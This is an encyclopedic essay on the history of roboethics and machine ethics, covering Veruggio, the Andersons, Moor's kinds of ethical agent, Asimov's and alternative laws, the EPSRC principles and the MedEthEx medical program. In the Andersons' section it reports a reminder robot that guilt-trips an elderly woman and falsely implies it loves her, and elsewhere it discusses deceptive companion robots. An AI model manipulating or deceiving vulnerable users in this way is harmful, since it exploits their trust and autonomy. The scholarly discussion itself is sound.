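# Roboethics and Machine Ethics: The Dispute over Whose Ethics Is at Stake

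## How the two fields began and the terms they use

Roboethics and machine ethics are two fields concerned with ethics and intelligent machines that took shape between 2002 and 2006. Roboethics, named by the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, is the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Machine ethics is the study of how to give a machine ethical principles that it uses to choose its own actions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, founded it. In ordinary speech both fields are called "robot ethics", which doesn't specify whether the human or the machine ought to be ethical. An engineer's refusal to mount a gun on a robot is a matter for roboethics, while machine ethics would cover an armed robot that worked out for itself that it ought not to fire.

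Both fields were related to computer ethics, the older study of how people ought to build and use computers, which had long dealt with privacy, hacking and software ownership. Veruggio (2006) wrote in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that roboethics shares many sensitive topics with computer ethics. The Andersons argued that machine ethics is different because in computer ethics only people do any ethical reasoning.

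### Roboethics, 2002 to 2006

Veruggio, of the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. The worry behind it was a little older. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, recalled that Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* in March 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and that the physicist and Nobel laureate Joseph Rotblat had spoken against thinking robots that copy themselves. An academic forerunner was "technoethics", the ethical dimension of technology, which the theologian José María Galván spoke about at a conference on humanoid robots at Waseda University in 2001. The subject had come out of Galván's work with Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa.

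The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place in Sanremo in January 2004. Veruggio's school, Dario's laboratory in Pisa and a pontifical theological institute in Rome organised it. They invited philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and moralists to meet robot builders, and Veruggio formally proposed the name "roboethics" there.

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to two days of debate and heard some robot builders maintain that their work was strictly technical and carried no social or moral responsibility. Others cared about good and bad conduct in the near term, such as how robots should respect people and help the elderly. A few looked further ahead and wondered whether rich countries should develop robots differently to make them more useful to poor countries. Cerqui sorted people by their views of roboticists' responsibilities to others, and her scheme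 does not include the robot's own judgement.

Institutions took up the subject within the year. In February 2004 participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration, which reads more like promotion than ethics. It promised that robots would be partners to human beings and called on public organisations to introduce robots so that the public would come to accept them. The Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, took a more sober approach and set up a technical committee on roboethics in 2004. Its members, Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie, were all roboticists. The committee organised a workshop in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, during the society's conference on robotics and automation.

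The largest of these efforts was the Roboethics Atelier, a working meeting that EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, funded in 2005. Veruggio's school proposed it jointly with Sant'Anna and the French laboratory LAAS, and coordinated it. In April 2005 Veruggio still expected it to take place in Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa in February and March 2006. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their interest in applied ethics and their openness to other cultures, and asked each for a major contribution in their area of expertise.

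The result was the Roboethics Roadmap, with contributions from more than 50 people in the sciences and humanities. The planners had hoped for a common language among the disciplines and a "Rosetta Stone" that would adjust ethical guidelines to different cultures and faiths, but Veruggio described the Roadmap as a first release, a preliminary classification of sensitive problems and explicitly not a declaration of principles. It covers the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, and leaves aside what Veruggio called artificial ethics, a code of conduct built into the robot's control system.

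### Machine ethics, 1987 to 2006

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine* in 1987, apparently for the first time, according to an older version of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*. Waldrop made a point that the later field would repeat: because a computer has no knowledge of us, anyone who tries to make one behave ethically has to spell out their own conceptions of right and wrong, and may come to understand them better. Others worked on the problem under different names. In 2000 Colin Allen and two co-authors wrote about "artificial moral agents" and proposed a moral version of the Turing test, which would require a machine to give acceptable answers to ethical dilemmas.

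In *Towards Moral Machines*, a published conversation, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) date the Andersons' idea of machine ethics to the turn of the century, when most people still considered it science fiction. The couple wrote a first paper, "Towards Machine Ethics", with Chris Armen for a 2004 workshop in San Jose. The following year the three chaired a symposium on machine ethics, one of eight in the Fall Symposium Series of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to AAAI, it took place at the Hyatt Regency Crystal City in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005. It drew mainly computer scientists and philosophers, whereas the Sanremo meeting had brought in jurists and theologians.

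AAAI's (2005) technical report from the meeting contains 19 papers, whose authors shared neither a method nor a view of what ethics consists of. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed using deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. In their scheme, a computer checks a proof that an action is permissible or obligatory, and the same proof, translated into English, explains why the robot acted. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed the strict rule that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

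In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Thomas Powers (2006) drew on Kant's categorical imperative, which permits people to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they could will everyone to follow. A machine might test a maxim for consistency and then class the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers recognized that such a test may rule out only obviously self-contradictory maxims and so be of little use. The approach still seemed worth pursuing to him because a computer can handle a theory made of rules.

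Marcello Guarini took the opposite approach, using neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Guarini had them classify moral cases to explore particularism, a family of views that play down the role of general principles in moral judgement. Guarini granted that particularists may have some legitimate insights but concluded that they may underestimate how much certain principles matter.

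Rzepka and Araki (2005), of Hokkaido University, made the least philosophical proposal. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, they wanted a household robot to take its common sense from Japanese web pages. Their program counts how often people write that they like, love, dislike or hate a thing, with love and hate weighing 1.3 times as much as the milder words. For example, beer scores well and warm beer scores badly. The program also looks up what usually follows from an action, so that escaping, which is normally neutral, counts as negative during a robbery. Rzepka and Araki thought that relying on web pages would act as a safety valve, since ordinary people rarely write about extraordinary schemes. They found about 40.9 times as much on the web about what to do with a cut finger as about what to do when one rules the world. They admitted that the majority is not always right, and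 they had not yet tried the combined system, even on a simulated robot.

Some contributors were more concerned with the limits of machine ethics. In their 2011 edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson recall Steve Torrance's argument at the symposium that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern or appraisal. If Torrance is right, a machine might still do the right thing, but it could not deserve moral praise or be wronged.

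In the summer of 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Bringsjord's group and Powers developed their proposals in it, and *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) discussed the need for the field. Within about two years, two IEEE societies had provided a place for work on the ethics of robot builders and of robots themselves.

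### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

The special issue also contained the classification that gave machine ethics much of its vocabulary. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, asked in what sense a machine could be ethical and distinguished several senses that people often confuse. He gave a fuller version in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and retold it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

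The weakest kind of ethical agent is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designer has constrained to behave well but that does not represent any ethical principle. Moor's example is the cash machine, which has to pay out the right amount, checks that the customer has the funds, and often limits daily withdrawals, but contains no rule about honesty.

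An explicit ethical agent, by contrast, represents ethical principles and calculates from them what to do, even when they conflict. Moor had no everyday example and in 2009 still called a sophisticated agent of this kind futuristic, so the example is an imaginary robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first. Anderson and Anderson report Moor's comparison with a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and rates them by how well they serve the aim of checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent its situation, identify the actions open to it and rate them by some ethical theory.

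Full ethical agents make ethical judgements too, but they also have the consciousness, intentions and free will that we usually ascribe to human adults, Moor's example of such agents. Moor thought researchers could work on explicit agents while leaving open whether a robot could ever become a full one.

The labels describe where a machine's ethics comes from and do not guarantee good behaviour. Moor allowed for implicit unethical agents, such as a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. He conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree, and a neural network that has learned to sort moral cases, like Guarini's, does not fit either label well. The 2006 version of the scheme also included "normative agents", machines such as theorem-proving programs that we can judge by how well they do their job, with no ethics involved. The scheme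 is still discussed, and Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether its four categories remain useful for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

Moor uses "robot ethics" as another name for machine ethics, the Andersons' field, because the phrase suggests artificial agency. Readers who come to Moor from Veruggio may mistake it for roboethics.

### The Three Laws

Authors in both fields often return to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he introduced in the short story "Runaround", dated to 1942 by the Andersons in Scientific American. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov later added a "Law Zero", which forbids robots to harm humanity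 as a whole or let it come to harm.

The plot of "Runaround" depends on how the laws are ranked. A robot nicknamed Speedy gets stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the danger of carrying it out. In Robohub's retelling, the humans in charge break the deadlock by putting themselves at risk, so that the First Law overrides everything else. Under a strict ranking, the order alone should have sent Speedy forward. Asimov creates the deadlock by having the humans give the order casually and by making this robot's drive to protect itself unusually strong. So even in the story that introduced them, the laws behaved more like forces of varying strength than like a fixed ranking.

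Asimov wrote his laws of robotics for robots, not their makers, to follow, and Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents because they consult the laws before they act. A real machine would first have to recognise the things the laws mention. Rzepka and Araki found the laws logical enough but expected their own robot to have trouble with the verb "harm".

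## Roboethics: the ethics of the people who make and use robots

Unlike Asimov, Veruggio began with the people who build robots. In *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, the full report of the Genoa meeting, Veruggio (2006) asked whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of roboticists, and chose the humans. He knew of papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions and of predictions that robots might become moral entities at least equal to humans, but he left both subjects out of the roadmap's first release. At that point he was deciding what to study first. His claim that robots cannot have ethics at all came slightly later and needs a different defence.

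### The comparison with nuclear physics

Veruggio wanted to start at once because of what had happened in other sciences. Nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists had to face the ethics of their work under pressure, after shocking events or public alarm, and in many countries people demanded that research be stopped or strictly controlled. Concern about science had grown after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and, more recently, after biotechnologists turned to human reproduction. Robotics had not yet had a dramatic case, so roboticists still had time to work out their ethics before an accident forced them to. Veruggio liked the name "roboethics" partly because it recalls bioethics.

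The comparison with nuclear physics also supports Veruggio's choice to study the ethics of people rather than robots. Nobody expected a reactor to behave morally, and when Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued their manifesto on thermonuclear weapons in 1955, they addressed it to scientists. But the comparison is limited because a reactor does not choose between actions. Veruggio expected that robots able to learn would sometimes behave in ways their designers could not predict, and nuclear physics offers little guidance on that.

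Veruggio's advice on unpredictable robots was mostly about engineering. For humanoid robots, he recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever they cannot guarantee its correct behaviour. He also wanted a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers, encryption of personal data, and locks against illegal use. These measures restrain the robot from outside or help trace its actions to a responsible person. A robot could have all of them without representing any ethical principles, so in Moor's terms it would be at most an implicit ethical agent.

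Later work examined particular applications. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) described a method that starts with the technical risks of an application and then compares them with shared values, such as those in the European Charter of Fundamental Rights. Their example was a robot that looks after people at home. The right to dignity means that the robot must not injure anyone, so its designers must consider whether it is reliable, whether criminals might tamper with it, and whether anyone can later trace why it acted as it did. The robot may also cause psychological harm if an old person loses human company or a child confuses the artificial with the natural. Fiorella Operto, Veruggio's colleague at the School of Robotics, who had helped to organise the Sanremo symposium, added that engineers who model human emotions and gestures often copy stereotypes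 of race, class and gender into their robots.

### The arguments for a human ethics

Veruggio made his most sweeping argument in *Model behaviour*, a short column for *The Engineer*. He wrote that roboethics is not the ethics of robots, because to have ethics one must be a person with free will and the freedom to act, which robots are not. The column is undated but probably from 2007, since it mentions a report in April that South Korea was drawing up an ethical charter for robots, and Science's *Robot Ethics* (2007) dates the charter to that year.

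In 2010 Veruggio expanded the argument, saying that only beings with reason and free will can bear moral responsibility. He rejected what he called the Pinocchio principle, the idea that a machine which copies human functions more and more perfectly will eventually become human. In his view, a robot that displays an emotion is only using emotional language, and it is the human in front of it who feels. Veruggio blamed much of the confusion on using the same words for people and machines. He proposed marking the words with an asterisk when they refer to machines, so that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. Without the asterisk, he thought, people reason like someone who sees a thing with four legs and concludes that it must be a dog.

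The weak point is the premise that ethics requires free will, which Veruggio asserted more than he defended. The premise is plausible if "having ethics" means being morally responsible, but the need for free will is much less obvious if it means choosing actions by ethical principles. Under Veruggio's own notation, a robot could have ethics* in the way that it has intelligence*.

He also knew that others saw robots differently. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, listed four views, as the Roadmap did, without choosing among them:

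- Many people think robots are nothing but machines and will never have free will, or more autonomy than their designers put in. Roboethics would then resemble ordinary engineering ethics.
- Galván saw an ethical dimension in robots because technology, like language, is part of what distinguishes humans from animals.
- The philosopher Luciano Floridi counted artificial agents as moral agents if they can perform good or evil actions, even if they have no free will, mental states or responsibility.
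- J. Storrs Hall expected robots to become a new species, better than humans morally as well as intellectually.

Floridi's view is the most awkward for Veruggio. Floridi can grant that robots have no free will and still call them moral agents.

A more modest argument does not depend on free will. *Roboethics*, a 2011 editorial by Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos in an IEEE robotics magazine, describes robots as tools that are unaware of the choices their creators made. It concludes that the creators bear the moral responsibility for what the robots do, good or bad. This view has practical appeal, since a manufacturer who could blame the robot would have less reason to make it safe.

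Robots that learn are harder to fit into this argument, because it seems unfair to blame designers for something they could not foresee. A defender of Veruggio can reply that the designers knew the machine would sometimes surprise them and released it anyway. Designers can limit a robot's autonomy and install a recorder without predicting its every action. Users have duties too. Veruggio worried that people who work through remote-controlled robots might feel they share responsibility with the machine, and so stop thinking about the ethics of what they do.

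Veruggio's other reasons were about priorities. The Roadmap covered roughly the next ten years, and only developments that its contributors could reasonably infer from existing robotics. This excluded robot consciousness, free will and dignity, and the question of whether robots deserve the rights of human workers. He considered other problems urgent: terrorism, military robots (especially if a country used them against people without such technology), and biorobotics, including implants and the enhancement of human bodies. He also listed unequal access to technology and its effects on the global distribution of wealth and power. In 2010 he said that we should secure human rights for everyone on earth before we discuss rights for robots.

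The ten-year horizon is a good reason to put off the question of robot rights. Veruggio also gave it as a reason for leaving out artificial ethics, but it is less convincing there, because a household robot might have to weigh one person's safety against another person's orders long before anyone suspects it is conscious.

Military robots were the hardest case for him. In 2006 he listed unemotional behaviour, "potentially more ethical than humans", among the possible benefits of robot soldiers, and listed their unpredictability and the problem of who would be liable for their crimes as drawbacks. By 2010 he was more firmly opposed. He argued that robots could not reliably tell enemies from friends or bystanders, that every program has bugs, and that an enemy could hack a robot and turn it on its own side. He also held that only human beings may decide the fate of other human beings. He thought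 no nation should give robots a "license to kill" without an international debate, and he wanted a chapter on robots added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

He thought humans should have the highest rank in the chain of control that cost-benefit and risk analyses allow, and that someone should check the ethics of any robot that may override a human decision. He did not insist on human approval for every action a robot takes. That concession is sensible, but it means some robots will act on their own in situations that matter morally.

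The argument that assumes least is that roboethics must come before any ethics built into robots. Veruggio wrote in the Roadmap that unless roboethics takes deep root in society, the premises for building an artificial ethics into robots will be missing. Before engineers can program a robot to behave acceptably, someone has to decide what is acceptable, and Veruggio and colleagues gave that task to roboethics. The task will be hard because robots will be sold worldwide and cultures disagree about privacy, implants and even the concept of human life. Veruggio also thought that scientists who stay out of the debate help the strongest party, which he took to be multinational corporations.

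People who want to build ethical machines can accept all of this. The argument leaves open how much agreement is enough. No society has finished working out its ethics, and engineers could reasonably start in a narrow area where most people already agree.

### Murphy and Woods's alternative laws

Veruggio quoted the Three Laws in the Roadmap, called them farsighted, and asked whether they could become the ethics of robots, but he did not answer the question. He also left open whether it is contradictory to build ethics into a robot while making it more autonomous. Researchers outside his project who also put human responsibility first did address the laws.

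In 2009, Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. They saw Asimov's laws as a literary device. They thought he was less interested in robot design than in the gap between what people hope for from robots and what robots can do, which let him explore ambiguous language and the limits of technology. But the public had come to expect real robots to follow the laws, journalists often brought them up, and even doctors had discussed robotic surgery in terms of them. Murphy and Woods wanted roboticists to resist that pressure.

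They borrowed the term "functional morality" for Asimov's assumption that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. He neglected "operational morality", which connects a robot's actions to the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who make, commission, deploy and handle it.

Their criticism of the First Law was partly practical. Armed robots already existed, and many robots of the time detected people only by indirect cues such as heat and movement. They objected more to the law making the robot responsible for safety, when product liability law holds its owner or manufacturer responsible. Accountability also requires explaining one's decisions to other people and facing consequences if they find the explanation inadequate, which robots do not do. Under the alternative first law, a human may not deploy a robot unless the humans and robot together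 meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

Murphy and Woods thought their own profession often fell short of this. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon team driving autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles had to stop in Kansas because it lacked some of the necessary permissions. Some research groups preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. Like Veruggio, Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry black boxes. They also thought a robot that loses its signal should return home or stop, which was not yet standard.

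They objected to the Second Law because robots could not follow open-ended conversation, but this objection has dated now that AI systems converse freely. Their more lasting objection was to the assumption that the human is always the superior and everything the human says is an order. In their version, a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. It might ignore a hacker, ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's confirmation, or nod its camera to acknowledge a passer-by in a hospital corridor.

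They found that designers had often neglected the self-protection that the Third Law requires. A cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs, but many bomb-disposal robots depend entirely on a remote operator, who may be tired and sees events after a delay. They compared this to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. Their alternative gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly to other agents and that the first two laws still hold. Humans would not always have complete control. For example, when there is too little time for a human to react, a pilot may be unable to override software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

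Two of these three laws still begin "A robot must". But Murphy and Woods called their laws human-centred and explained the second as a requirement on how people build robots, which places the duty on the designer. The designer can only fulfil it by building a machine that can tell who is speaking, what authority that person has and when to hand over control. Human responsibility, as Murphy and Woods understood it, therefore requires the machine to make quite a lot of decisions, and they noted the irony that their laws call for more capable robots.

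### The British principles of robotics

A British group went further in treating robots as ordinary products. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat for experts in robotics, law, industry, the arts and social science. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, took part. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), she recalled that the retreat arose from a worry that the British public might reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food. Like Veruggio, the organisers had learned from another science's trouble with the public, though according to Bryson their concern was largely economic.

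Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, wrote the first draft of the principles on the back of an envelope. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), she argued that robots cannot understand or reason with laws in ordinary language, but the people who design, buy, use and modify them can. Law and ethics also hold these people responsible. She therefore concluded that we need laws for roboticists, not robots, a point she credited to the roboticist Alan Winfield. A small group including Winfield and Bryson then worked on the draft and added two rules. In *draft ethical principles of robotics*, Winfield invited comments on the result under a post called "Revising Asimov".

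Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, set out the five principles, which in plain terms are:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make sure that they are safe and secure.
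4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Bryson explained the first three principles as corrections of Asimov. Asimov forbade robots to harm people, but the group held that a robot is not a responsible party and so cannot kill, though people can use it to kill. Most of those present would have liked to rule out that use entirely. They accepted the exception for national security because armies already used robots as weapons, and a principle everyone knew to be false would have had little influence. Asimov's demand for obedience also treats the robot as a moral agent, so the second principle is instead that people should obey the law. Robots have no selves to protect, so the third principle protects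 people from badly made robots.

Edwards's envelope allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", but the group dropped the phrase during drafting. Boden and colleagues explained that nobody should arm a robot to defend itself, even against theft or vandalism, and noted that this goes further than existing law.

They also called Asimov's laws fictional devices that do not work in practice. A robot can't know all the ways a human might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. Their most important objection was that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law should apply to the humans who design and use them. Better technology might solve the practical problems, but it would not answer this objection.

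Some roboticists objected to the fourth principle, telling Bryson that a companion robot has to deceive lonely people to comfort them. She replied that this should be tested by experiment, and that people already become attached to fictional characters without being deceived. Others complained that the principle rules out robots ever being more than ordinary machines. Bryson went further than the principles. She accepted that building a robot that suffers might be feasible, but thought it would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. Since people own robots, and owning persons is wrong, she argued that nobody should make a robot that is a person. Veruggio had only put off the question of robots' moral standing, but Bryson wanted manufacturers to make sure it never arises.

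The British Standards Institution incorporated the principles into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson regards them as the origin of the five AI principles that the OECD and the G20 countries adopted in 2019, with a principle about human wellbeing in place of the one about weapons.

The weakest part of the British position is the claim that one or more humans will always be legally and morally responsible if a robot breaks the law. A reader of Edwards's blog suggested that if a robot is in a situation neither its maker nor its user could reasonably have predicted, either nobody is to blame or we start to think of the robot as the agent. Edwards told her readers that the law already has adequate models in negligence, product liability and liability for animals, though the results might need adjusting. Boden and colleagues proposed a register like the one for cars,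 so that an injured person would at least know where to start, and allowed designers and users to share liability. These arrangements can settle who pays, because a legislator can make owners pay for accidents that were not their fault. But neither these arrangements nor the fact that a robot deserves no moral blame shows that a human always deserves it.

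## Machine ethics: ethical reasoning carried out by the machine

Susan Anderson defined the scope of the new field in a paper for the 2005 symposium, published in AAAI's report. She noted that "adding an ethical dimension" to a machine can mean two things. The designer may follow an ethical principle and build matching limits into the machine, in which case the designer does all the ethical thinking and the work belongs to computer ethics. Alternatively, the designer may give the machine a principle, or a set of solved dilemmas from which it can learn one, and the machine uses it to guide its own actions. Anderson reserved the name "machine ethics" for this second approach.

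By Anderson's definition, most of what Veruggio asked of engineers, such as locks and limits on autonomy, is computer ethics. She thought we can tell that a machine is reasoning ethically when it can judge a dilemma it has not seen before. This test isn't quite enough, because a neural network can sort new cases without a principle to cite. By 2007 the Andersons put more weight on justification. They held that a machine lacks something essential if it gives the right answers but cannot explain them by a principle. In Moor's terms, they wanted explicit ethical agents.

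### Why give a machine principles?

The Andersons' first reason is that people cannot supervise everything an autonomous machine does. We want machines to take over jobs that are dangerous, unpleasant or short of workers. The Andersons compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which someone steers around the room, with a Roomba, which finds its own way. A Roomba that needed someone to direct its every turn would save little work. Designers can list in advance everything a cash machine might do and add a safeguard for each action, but they cannot do this for a robot that cares for old people.

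The Andersons illustrate the problem with a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the medication is. A relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. The robot also promises to remind her when her favourite show is on. When it does, she has guests and sends it away, and it answers, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons find that the robot fails to respect her autonomy, probably breaches her privacy, and falsely suggests that it could love her. They also doubt that it could tell when something more important should override a promise.

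The example shows that even simple robots raise ethical problems, but it is weaker evidence that they need ethical principles. A careful designer could remove the lecture and the line about love, and ask for the woman's consent to the video link. Only the promise clearly requires the robot to weigh one duty against another when the situation arises.

The argument from unforeseen cases is better. If a designer programs the right behaviour only for particular situations, the machine has no guidance in others. A principle can apply to situations the designer never thought of, and the Andersons hoped it might carry over to new domains.

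The Andersons also thought that people would not trust a machine with their welfare unless it could justify its actions by principles they found reasonable. They likened this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. The comparison is loose, since Kant praised people who consciously follow a principle, and the Andersons did not require a machine to be conscious. But their practical point doesn't depend on Kant, because critics can find and correct a machine's mistakes if it states the principle it actually used.

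The last reason builds on Waldrop's point that programmers have to spell out their ideas of right and wrong. The Andersons added that programming an ethical theory may expose contradictions in it, and they liked Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest". In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they say that trying to build ethical machines improved their own understanding of ethics.

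The Andersons even thought that machines might behave better than people. People favour themselves and those close to them, get carried away by emotion, and overlook some of their options, while a machine could apply a principle impartially every time. However, it would apply a mistaken principle just as consistently. As a safeguard, the Andersons wanted to keep machines from acting autonomously wherever ethicists disagree about what is right. They didn't think such disagreements made ethics relative. In their view, ethicists agree about a great deal, and a machine with a limited job doesn't need an answer to every dilemma.

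### Right action without responsibility

Many philosophers share Veruggio's view that ethics requires free will, and add consciousness and intentions. The Andersons replied that this view confuses being morally responsible for an action with doing the right thing and justifying it. Moral responsibility requires intentions and some kind of free will, and it would be hard to establish that a machine has them. But a machine can do the right thing and justify it without either, they argued, if it acts as morality requires and cites an acceptable principle that it is following.

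This is a good reply, since we can ask whether a medical program recommended the right treatment without asking whether it deserves praise. But it requires the Andersons to give up any claim that the machine could be to blame for a mistake. They can accept that, since they wanted machines to behave well and did not need them to be culpable.

A machine's lack of emotion is a harder objection to dismiss. The Andersons agreed that acting morally requires sensitivity to suffering, which in humans depends on having had similar feelings. But they saw no reason why a machine could not account for suffering in its calculations without feeling anything, and added that strong emotions often stop people from following their principles. A machine that feels nothing must still get its information about suffering from another source, which in the Andersons' own medical program was the human user.

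### MedEthEx, a medical advisor

The Andersons and Chris Armen began with the theory that looked easiest to program. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program named after Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as moral arithmetic. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person affected, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone, and recommends the action with the highest total. The highest total can go to killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong.

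They therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. Ross gave no method except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The team worried that people could then rationalise whatever they wanted to do, and tried to have a machine learn the missing method from cases.

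The program MedEthEx deals with one dilemma in medicine, a field its developers chose because they thought ethicists agree more there than in other fields. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties are relevant, and each action gets a score for each duty on a scale from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction):

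- **Avoiding harm (nonmaleficence).** An action scores +2 if it is likely to prevent severe harm, and −2 if it is likely to result in severe harm that the health worker could have prevented.
- **Doing good (beneficence).** An action scores +2 if it is likely to improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 if the other action would have done so.
- **Respect for autonomy.** Trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

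A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding of the medical facts and enough freedom from both outside pressure, such as lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them. The table lists the scores for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy, in that order.

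| Patient's decision | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
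| Refuses simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program learned by inductive logic programming, a method that finds general rules from true and false examples. The four cases in the table were the true examples, and the same cases with the two actions swapped were the false ones. The program started from the hypothesis that every action is better than every other, which is too general. It then added and tightened conditions until they fit all the true examples and none of the false ones.

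To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. It learned that the first action is better if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The difference for autonomy is at least 3.
2. The difference is at least −1 for avoiding harm, −3 for doing good and −1 for autonomy.
3. The difference is at least 1 for avoiding harm and −2 for autonomy.
4. The difference is at least 3 for doing good and −2 for autonomy.

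In the antibiotic case, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and 3. The 3 for autonomy satisfies the first condition, so accepting is better, even though the patient will probably die. Subtracting the other way gives 4, 4 and −3. The −3 for autonomy is too low for any of the four conditions, so the program does not also recommend trying again.

Suppose instead that the patient refuses the same antibiotic out of an irrational fear. Accepting the refusal then scores only +1 for autonomy, and the differences in favour of trying again become 4, 4 and −2. These satisfy the third condition, so the health worker should try again. This case was not among the four used in training.

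Under the learned rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. This means accepting the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and trying again in the other seven. The Andersons reported that the rule gave the right answer in all 14 cases outside the training set, and believed that nobody had stated it before.

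Anderson and colleagues also observed that fixed weights for the duties could not have captured these judgements, and two of the training cases show why. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *s* the combined weight of the other two duties. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*s*, while the chemotherapy case requires 2*s* > 2*a*. No positive weights satisfy both. A fully autonomous refusal therefore works more like a veto than like a heavily weighted consideration.

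MedEthEx is a neat demonstration on a very small problem. It covers one type of dilemma with two possible actions, and it leaves out justice, the fourth duty in the medical theory the team used. With only 18 cases, an ethicist could have written down all the answers. The Andersons assumed a consensus among medical ethicists without surveying them. They took the right answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the judgement of their own team's ethicist. The 14 correct answers show that the rule extends those judgements consistently, but they are not independent evidence that the judgements are right.

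People also make many of the ethical judgments before the program starts to calculate. Someone has to decide that a long-standing religious belief leaves a patient fully autonomous while an irrational fear does not, and some doctors would disagree. MedEthEx asks the user questions and turns the answers into scores, so a wrong answer about the patient's state of mind can reverse the advice.

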